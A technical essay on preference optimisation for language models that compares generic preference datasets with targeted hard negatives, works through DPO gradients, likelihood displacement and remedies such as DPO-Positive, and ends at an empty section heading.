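# Targeted Negative Examples versus Scale in Preference Data for AI Alignment

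## Preference data, generic datasets and targeted negatives

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on example answers so that it follows instructions. For preference optimisation, the developers collect prompts with two responses each, mark one response as better, and train the model to favour it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

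A prompt with two responses marked in this way is a preference pair, in which the better response is called chosen and the worse is called rejected. Most public collections of pairs are generic datasets, which cover many kinds of prompt (factual questions, mathematics, code, creative writing) and do not target any particular failure. A developer whose model has one persistent fault can instead build a much smaller set of pairs around that fault. Both kinds of data cost money to make and take time to train on, so it matters which improves the model more.

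### One picture, several captions

Suppose a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, has to caption a photograph of a dog on grass. The chosen response is "A dog lies on the grass." Any worse caption could be the rejected response. One candidate is "A dog lies on the grass beside a frisbee", although the photograph contains no frisbee. Another candidate, "Grass the dog of of lying", is incoherent.

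The incoherent caption is an easy negative because the model already separates it from the chosen caption and would almost never generate it. The frisbee caption is a hard negative because it shares nearly all its words with the chosen caption, and the model may well assign it a high probability, since dogs, lawns and frisbees often appear together. It is also a targeted negative because it shows one identified failure, naming an object that is not in the image.

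Hardness and targeting often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. But a rejected caption can have either property without the other.

| Rejected caption | Hard? | Targeted at absent objects? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog lies on the grass beside a frisbee. | Yes | Yes |
| On the grass a dog is lying there. | Yes | No |
| Two submarines surround a grand piano. | No | Yes |
| Grass the dog of of lying. | No | No |

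The clumsy second caption is hard because it is accurate and close to the chosen one, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid inventing objects. The submarines are invented objects, but a competent model already leaves them out. Hardness also depends on the model and changes during training. Once the model stops adding frisbees to lawns, the frisbee caption becomes easier, though it still illustrates the same failure. An experiment that compares frisbee captions with gibberish therefore varies both hardness and targeting, and a gain could come from either.

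### From pairs to a training signal

One way to learn from pairs is to train a reward model, a model that gives a response a numerical score. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

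Here $r_w$ is the score of the chosen response (the winner), $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one (the loser), and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a two-point lead for the chosen response gives about 88%, and a two-point deficit gives about 12%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is about 0.13 for the two-point lead and 2.13 for the two-point deficit. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to every caption of the dog would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

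In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second step trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result about the penalised objective: its best solution ties the reward of a response to how much likelier the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and a frozen copy of it:

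$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (in the example, the photograph and the request), $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is a mean over all of them. The model in training gives the whole response $y$ a probability of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logarithm of their ratio, $\Delta(y)$, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

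The margin is the difference $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, before multiplication by $\beta$. It measures how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. At the first step the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, including the one with the gibberish caption. If training then doubles the probability of the correct caption and halves that of the frisbee caption, the margin rises to about 1.39 and, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. If training instead doubled the probability of both captions, the margin would stay at zero.

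$\beta$ sets how closely the method keeps the model to its reference. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model's probabilities have to shift from the reference before the loss levels off. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, but the actual probabilities may not both move that way.

The margin is separate from the quality gap, which is how much better one response is than the other, as judged from outside the model. A human judge may see a wide quality gap between the true caption and the frisbee caption even when the model assigns them about the same probability.

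*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO needs two models in memory where RLHF needs four, but is more sensitive to wrong labels and performs worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. RLHF's separate reward model can reduce the effect of some wrong labels. Standard DPO also uses pairs fixed in advance, so the model doesn't generate new responses to be judged during training.

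### How generic datasets are built

The best-known generic dataset is UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *UltraFeedback* (2023). They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It included strong and weak members of the same model families so that writing style would not be a reliable sign of quality. To vary the responses further, each model also received a short principle, such as an instruction to be honest. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced 340,025 comparison pairs.

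Most DPO work uses a reduced version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the selection: the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one, which leaves 61,100 training pairs. This random selection makes the negatives generic. A rejected response may contain a factual error, ignore half of the question, or be nearly as good as the chosen one. It also comes from a fixed pool of models from 2023, so its faults may differ from those of the model being trained. Only by coincidence does UltraFeedback contain on-policy responses, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained.

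In a check on 400 UltraFeedback pairs by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, since ties counted as a third outcome. The human judges agreed with one another no more often, which suggests that many of the comparisons are close calls. A more serious concern is that some chosen and rejected labels may be reversed. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs. Reward models also make mistakes, so some of these labels may be correct, but a sizeable minority of pairs may still train a model towards the worse response.

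Two more faults limit what a generic dataset can fix. The prompts include every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so a model trained on the original release has already been trained on the test questions. Cui and colleagues also did not add safety conversations on purpose. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs and found that two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels settle conflicts between helpfulness and safety in one particular way. Agreement so close to chance would also fit labels that carry very little information about safety. On either reading, adding more of the same pairs is a poor way to fix a safety problem.

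Other generic datasets differ in size and source. TuluDPO merges more than seven earlier sources, including UltraFeedback, into 272,898 pairs. HelpSteer is far smaller, with 10,681 prompts, and its ratings come from human annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million public pairs to train reward models and kept 26 million after checks by people and by language models. In an experiment on an early version of that pool, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the small starting set. With checked pairs, performance kept rising as the data grew. Scale can clearly help, so a fair test of targeted negatives has to compare them with clean general data.

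### How to make a targeted negative

Developers usually build a rejected response around a failure in one of four ways. The first is to collect the model's own mistakes and have someone correct them. If a caption wrongly mentions a frisbee, it becomes the rejected response, and the same caption without the frisbee becomes the chosen one. The second is to insert an error into a good response. Code-Preference-Pairs, for example, contains over 55,000 pairs in which the rejected program is the chosen one with bugs added. The third is to keep the response and change the input, for instance by erasing a dog from a photograph so that a true caption becomes false. The fourth is to search for responses that a scorer misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, steer a language model word by word towards bad responses that a reward model rates highly and towards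 good ones that it rates poorly.

Unlike the first three methods, the search doesn't require anyone to know what the failure is, because the reward model's own scores guide it. But it can drift into text whose quality is unclear, so Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check that the supposedly bad responses were bad and the good ones good.

### The question and the three measurements

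Whether a fixed budget improves a model more when spent on further general pairs or on pairs about one failure depends on what the budget counts, because two datasets with the same number of pairs can differ a good deal in cost. UltraFeedback's recipe needs judgements on four responses to yield one pair for DPO. The selection methods tested in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) need judgements on only two, and their best datasets matched or beat fixed recipes with as little as a sixth of the annotation. Correcting a model's mistakes by hand may cost more per pair than either.

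The answer depends even more on what counts as improvement. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same two models on each of their five datasets with identical settings, so the bug-injected code pairs can be compared with TuluDPO, a set about five times as large. The scores below are percentages.

| Model and test | Before DPO | Code-Preference-Pairs | TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, writing programs (HumanEval) | 57.93 | 70.68 | 67.24 |
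| Llama 8B, science questions (ARC-C) | 54.95 | 45.05 | 57.93 |
| Llama 8B, average of 14 tests | 50.09 | 50.16 | 53.96 |
| Qwen 7B, writing programs (HumanEval) | 72.66 | 84.54 | 80.49 |
| Qwen 7B, science questions (ARC-C) | 59.22 | 59.56 | 60.32 |
| Qwen 7B, average of 14 tests | 56.55 | 58.11 | 59.56 |

The smaller set produces higher programming scores with both models but lower average scores. With Llama it also lowers the science score by almost ten points, a drop that does not occur with Qwen. The comparison cannot show that the injected bugs caused the programming gain, because every prompt in the smaller set is about code and ordinary code pairs might have done as well. Reporting only the programming score would have hidden the damage to Llama.

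A proper test of targeted negatives needs three measurements. One is how often the model names an object, such as a frisbee, that is not in the picture. This measure is easy to game, because a model could get a perfect score on frisbees by never using the word, even when one is in the picture.

Evaluation therefore also needs to measure correct behaviour that resembles the failure. In this example, the test counts how often the model still mentions a frisbee when the photograph contains one. If the captions stop mentioning real frisbees as well as invented ones, the training has over-corrected. One remedy is to add counterexample pairs, in which the photograph contains a frisbee and the chosen caption mentions it.

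The remaining measurement is general ability on tasks unrelated to the failure. Xiao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which performance falls below that of the fine-tuned starting model as preference training improves its own objective. This fall is not inevitable. Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train a 13-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and the model's average on standard question-answering benchmarks rose from 63.3 to 64.3. Reward models need the same check, because one that copes with altered text is of little use if it has become worse at judging normal text. Pathmanathan and Huang tested theirs both on unaltered pairs and on responses altered by padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling.

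## How a rejected response changes the model

A rejected response affects the model only through the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step. The gradient for a single pair is short enough to derive in full, and it explains much of why hard negatives sometimes help training and sometimes hurt it.

### One update

Write $m$ for the margin, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Since the reference model is frozen, only the trained model's two log-probabilities vary with the parameters $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

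$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big], \qquad g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x), \quad g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Each training step goes against the gradient, so it moves the parameters along $g_w$, the direction that raises the chosen response's probability fastest, and away from $g_l$, the corresponding direction for the rejected response. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, is close to 1 when training has moved the model towards the rejected response and close to 0 when it has moved the model far towards the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

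Every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, including the one with the gibberish caption. The weight depends on what training has changed, so at the first step it does not show which pairs are easy.

The weight on easy pairs then falls quickly. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ on one pair raises that pair's margin by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$. A gibberish caption has little in common with a true one, so their gradients differ greatly and the margin grows quickly. The frisbee caption's gradient is close to the true caption's, so that pair's margin grows slowly.

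Suppose a dataset has 10,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones. After some training, the scaled margin $\beta m$ has reached 4 for the easy pairs and only 0.2 for the hard ones. (With $\beta$ at 0.1, these are margins of 40 and 2.)

| Pairs | Number | Total weight at the start | Scaled margin later | Weight per pair later | Total weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 0.018 | 180 |
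| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 450 |

At the start of training, the easy pairs together carry ten times the weight of the hard ones. Later, the hard pairs carry 71% of the total weight even though they are one eleventh of the data, and it would take about 25,000 easy pairs to match them. By this arithmetic, a small set of hard negatives can steer the later part of training even within a large generic dataset.

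A pair can have a high weight without being useful, however. If its labels are reversed, a good model is slow to learn it, so the margin stays near zero or turns negative and the weight stays at 0.5 or above. Generic datasets may contain many such pairs. A pair of equally good captions can also keep a high weight, even though the model learns nothing of value from it. And because the weight only multiplies the bracket $g_w - g_l$, a weight of 0.45 doesn't help if the bracket is close to zero or points in a harmful direction.

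### When easy negatives swamp hard ones

Weighting each pair separately provides a protection that Direct Multi-Preference Optimization (DMPO), a loss used in recommendation, lacks. In recommendation, a language model predicts which song or book a user will choose next, and every item the user skipped can serve as a negative. DMPO compares one chosen item with many rejected ones, but it averages the rejected items before applying the sigmoid, so they all share one weight.

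If 14 of 15 rejected items are easy, with a scaled margin of 4, and one is hard, with a scaled margin of 0, the average margin is 3.73, which gives a shared weight of 0.023. The hard item would have a weight of 0.5 in a pair of its own. The easy items almost eliminate the influence of the one comparison that the model still gets wrong, and they also supply 14 of the 15 terms in the average gradient.

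Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. On a music dataset, a model trained with DMPO picked the right item from 21 candidates 62.2% of the time when trained with one negative per example, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with 15, even though the training loss kept falling. During training, the share of negatives to which the model assigned about the same probability as the chosen item, or a higher one, rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

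Their remedy selects the negatives the model rates above the chosen item or, if there are none, the cluster it rates most likely. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each one. With the same 15 negatives available, it used an average of 3.4 per example and raised accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6%. Without the selection step, accuracy was 58.8%, so the gain came almost entirely from leaving out easy negatives.

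This is good evidence that a few hard negatives can work better than many mixed ones, though they were selected for hardness, not to target a particular failure. The size of the effect depends on the loss. S-DPO, which also uses many negatives, kept improving as their number rose to 19, going from 63.9% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that S-DPO may already give less weight to negatives that the model separates well. For the same reason, ordinary DPO on separate pairs should be harmed less than DMPO.

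### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Even if hard negatives keep their weight, making them as hard as possible, with a rejected response that is almost a copy of the chosen one, causes a problem in the bracket, $g_w - g_l$. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the whole response is a sum with one term per token. Each term depends only on the prompt, that token and the tokens before it, so the two responses have identical terms until they first differ, and these terms cancel exactly in the bracket.

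Both responses in the frisbee pair begin with "A dog lies on the grass", so those words cancel. The pair then trains only the choice between ending the sentence there and continuing with "beside a frisbee". Some of the downward push falls on "beside", which is not an error, and this is one way such a pair can make correct captions of other pictures less likely. If two responses differ in the middle and then continue with the same words, those later words cancel only in part because they follow different text. A similar limit applies to whole datasets. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss and note that there is no learning signal when chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution.

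In tool calling, a model answers a request by naming a software function and filling in its parameters, and a single wrong parameter can make the call fail. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) built targeted negatives for this task from two checklists in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*. A global list names eight common errors, such as a missing parameter or an empty value. A local list gives examples of these errors for each tool. A large language model then edited correct calls so that each contained an error from the lists.

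In one of their pairs, a user requests the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. Both responses call the same two functions with the same values. The rejected one differs only in adding a parameter, "n": 4, to the area function, which does not accept it. When the researchers trained on such pairs with DPO, the gradient shrank towards zero, and the probability of both the correct and the wrong calls fell.

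The overall gradient was weak because the two gradients it combines nearly cancelled. The weight cannot explain the weakness, since a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5, about as high as it gets in normal training.

The researchers switched to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which compares each response with a fixed reference point instead of with its partner. The chosen and rejected terms then have separate weights and need not cancel. The researchers argue that KTO raises the correct token, assuming that the chosen term has the larger weight. If the weights were equal, the terms would cancel again.

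In practice, KTO worked well on this data. On one benchmark, which combines precision and recall on tool names and parameters into a score out of 100, four Qwen2.5 models averaged 50.5 before training, 79.0 after training with negatives from the global list alone, and 89.2 with negatives from both lists. Much of the first gain could come from the correct calls in the training data. The second gain is better evidence for targeting, because the change was in how specific the errors were.

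The same negatives failed badly as training data for a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 8.2 on this benchmark after reinforcement learning against that reward model, compared with 89.3 after KTO. The reward model had given a high score to a response full of stray code, plausibly because its training negatives were all near-misses and it never learned to give obviously bad responses low scores. Easy negatives can help teach a reward model to do this.

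### Likelihood displacement

The fall in the probability of the correct calls is an instance of a wider problem. The step that raises a pair's margin changes the log-probability of the chosen response by

$$\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term is the direct effect of making the chosen response more likely. The second is a side effect of making the rejected response less likely, which also lowers the chosen response's likelihood if their gradients point the same way. When $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the net effect is that the chosen response becomes less likely. The loss can still fall if the rejected response's likelihood drops further.

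Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt, where it had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

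Their explanation concerns the last step of the computation. The model summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words share, above all their negative meaning, and the difference may point towards "Yes".

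In a toy example with invented numbers, each token has two coordinates, one for negation and one for being an everyday reply. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), and the table shows the effect of moving the hidden state by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.2% |
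| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 87% |

The margin has risen by 2, so by DPO's own measure the step was a success.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition on gradients above. To test the formula, models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with different scores in each group. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores.

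Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the damage. Pairs with a high CHES score often had a longer rejected response, and the two responses were not necessarily worded alike. A developer therefore cannot find the risky pairs by comparing the texts alone.

The most serious result came from an attempt to make two models refuse more harmful requests. The researchers used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which already refused most such requests. They sampled two on-policy responses to each harmful prompt and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model ranked them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment, lowering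 the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, those whose two responses were most distinct to the model, prevented the drop and worked better than using all the data. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy, an extra loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. This counts against the idea that harder negatives are always better. Two refusals are hard for the model to tell apart, but pairing them doesn't isolate the failure the way pairing a refusal with compliance does.

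Later work still treats similar pairs as the most likely cause but has not confirmed this. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that attribute the problem to them, each with its own measure of similarity. It also reports that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so probability lost by the chosen response is unlikely to move to another correct one. Vision-language models show the same pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model rose early in DPO training, then fell markedly after step 1,000.

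Many models improve under DPO even though their chosen responses become less likely. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured the change token by token and found a likely reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, most tokens' log probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. That drop alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly all the rest. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model has got worse.

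### The asymmetry between chosen and rejected terms

The DPO loss treats the chosen and rejected log-probabilities symmetrically, but training can widen the margin between them more by lowering the rejected one than by raising the chosen one. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, consider a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin. Cutting the rejected response to 0.01 adds 2.30, and cutting it to 0.001 adds another 2.30. Further cuts can widen the margin without limit, while halving the chosen response's probability would reduce it by only 0.69.

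The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows as that probability approaches zero. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ offsets this growth, but not always enough. For vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces instability to easy negatives whose gradient contribution stays large and noisy even though the loss on the pair is small.

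Pushing down an already unlikely response also has an odd side effect, called the squeezing effect. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9.99% and 0.01%, and training pushes down the last one. That token has almost no probability to lose, but the gradient of its log-probability also involves the other tokens' scores, and the step raises each of these in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1 on the scores, the first token rises to 68%, while the second drops to 25% and the third to 7%. If the second token was the chosen response, it has lost probability to a token that appears in neither response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the effect is stronger when the rejected response is less likely.

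Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO changes response probabilities in Pythia-410M, a small language model. DPO raised the margin between chosen and rejected responses by 14.45 log units. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35, but that of chosen responses also fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55. The researchers then changed the training to lower each rejected response less strongly once its average token probability became low. The margin grew by only 8.48, but chosen responses gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost only 1.42. A bigger margin is therefore not a sign of better training.

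Both hard and easy negatives can make the chosen response less likely. When the model represents the two responses similarly, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the chosen one. When the rejected response is already very unlikely, lowering its probability further shifts probability to whatever was already most likely, which may not be the chosen response.

### DPO-Positive

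The best-known remedy is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\Delta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the chosen response has fallen by 2 log units and the rejected one by 6, the margin in ordinary DPO is 4. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 10, which lowers the bracket to −6, and the pair counts for more in training again. The gradient of the bracket also changes from $g_w - g_l$ to $(1+\lambda)g_w - g_l$. This helps with near-identical pairs because the gradients from their shared tokens no longer cancel, so training raises the probability of those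 tokens again. Once the chosen response is above its starting probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive's penalty keeps the chosen response near its starting probability but still lets training lower the loss without limit by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. In their toy test, DPO-Positive barely raised the probability of some chosen responses, and responses outside the training pairs became more likely. They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. When the two are weighted equally, driving the rejected response's probability to zero can add at most 0.69 to the margin.

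The gains on benchmarks are modest. The scores below are percentages, from one training run each.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, following instructions (IFEval) | 25.25 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions (IFEval) | 72.73 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| Qwen 0.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.45 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

DPO-Positive helps the small model but barely affects the larger one. Both datasets were general, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty would help with near-identical targeted pairs, where the case for using it is strongest.

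### Good ranking, broken text

All these losses reward the model for ranking the chosen response above the rejected one, but how well a model ranks unseen responses can be a very misleading test of how well it writes. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four responses about driving. On 600 unseen sets, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. With the same loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way within the training lengths tested.

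A shift in the hidden state caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for every prompt and position, and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, it lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 log units per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3 on average. A loss based on that difference barely changes in response, so nothing stops the shift from growing until it raises one token's score above all others. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model made that copy collapse too, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

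Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times the training, and an outside reward model scored its samples higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. The runs that collapsed scored each response by its average log-probability per token. With their setting of $\beta$, a pair's weight stayed substantial until the gap between its two responses reached about 42 log units per token. Ordinary DPO sums over the whole response instead, so the weight fades at a gap of about 0.3 per token. SimPO, a popular variant that also averages over tokens, collapsed in long runs that updated all the model's parameters. DPO-Positive did not prevent the problem either, as 24% of the samples from a long run degenerated.

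Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, runs that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce responses that the outside reward model scored above the base model's less often (rank correlation −0.78). The base model had no instruction training, which may exaggerate the pattern. Even so, a study that reports only how well its model distinguishes good responses from targeted negatives has not shown that the model writes better responses.

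## Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on better chosen responses or better rejected ones. Better chosen responses may need a stronger model or an expert writer, while better rejected responses need someone to find out how the model fails. Pan and colleagues argue that the result depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, even if both are weak. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative signals are structurally superior to positive ones.

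### The optimal distribution

The case for the chosen response starts from the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose a dataset has very many pairs for one prompt $x$. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the share of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that the best solution is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

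The case of two answers, $a$ and $b$, shows why. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, pairs that prefer $a$ to $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs that prefer $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits the odds between the two kinds of pair, so at the optimum $\beta[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)]$ equals the logarithm of those odds. So $\beta\Delta(a)$ equals $\log[\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)]$ plus a constant, which is the formula. The result holds whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

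Pan and colleagues infer that two very different sets of rejected responses can produce nearly the same model if the sets differ only on responses that are rare among the chosen ones. A small example shows when this fails. A prompt has three possible answers (a correct one, a near miss and nonsense), and $\beta$ is 1.

| Distribution | Correct | Near miss | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
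| Chosen responses | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Generic rejected responses | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Optimum with generic negatives** | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.0004 |
| Targeted rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| **Optimum with targeted negatives** | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

With generic negatives, the near miss gets a weight of 0.19/0.10 × 0.45 = 0.855 and the correct answer 0.80/0.30 × 0.50 = 1.333. After normalization, the near miss has a probability of 0.39. Training has almost eliminated nonsense, which the model rarely produced, but has barely reduced the near miss, its common error. The near miss is about twice as frequent as in the chosen data, because it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Targeted negatives make it more frequent among the rejected responses instead, which cuts its probability to 0.02. If the rejected responses came from the reference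 model, the optimum would equal the chosen distribution, with the near miss at 0.19.

Now suppose the chosen data are cleaner, at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The generic negatives then leave the near miss at only 0.03, and the targeted negatives leave it at 0.001. So the rejected responses matter most when they cover a failure that the chosen data still contain.

The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. At 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and even the original generic negatives reduce the near miss to 0.03. But the optimum then puts almost all the probability on the answer with the highest ratio, which can be the wrong one. If the generic rejected responses were split 0.40, 0.08 and 0.52, the near miss would rise to 0.83. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so these figures are a better guide to the direction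 in which training pushes the model than to where it ends up.

Corrected pairs break the assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. When an annotator deletes the frisbee from a caption, the rejected caption always appears opposite its own correction. If a near miss were chosen only over nonsense and rejected only in favor of the correct answer, DPO would learn to rank the correct answer first and nonsense last, however common each response was among the chosen and rejected responses overall. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the many targeted datasets that consist of corrected pairs.

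### Holding one side fixed

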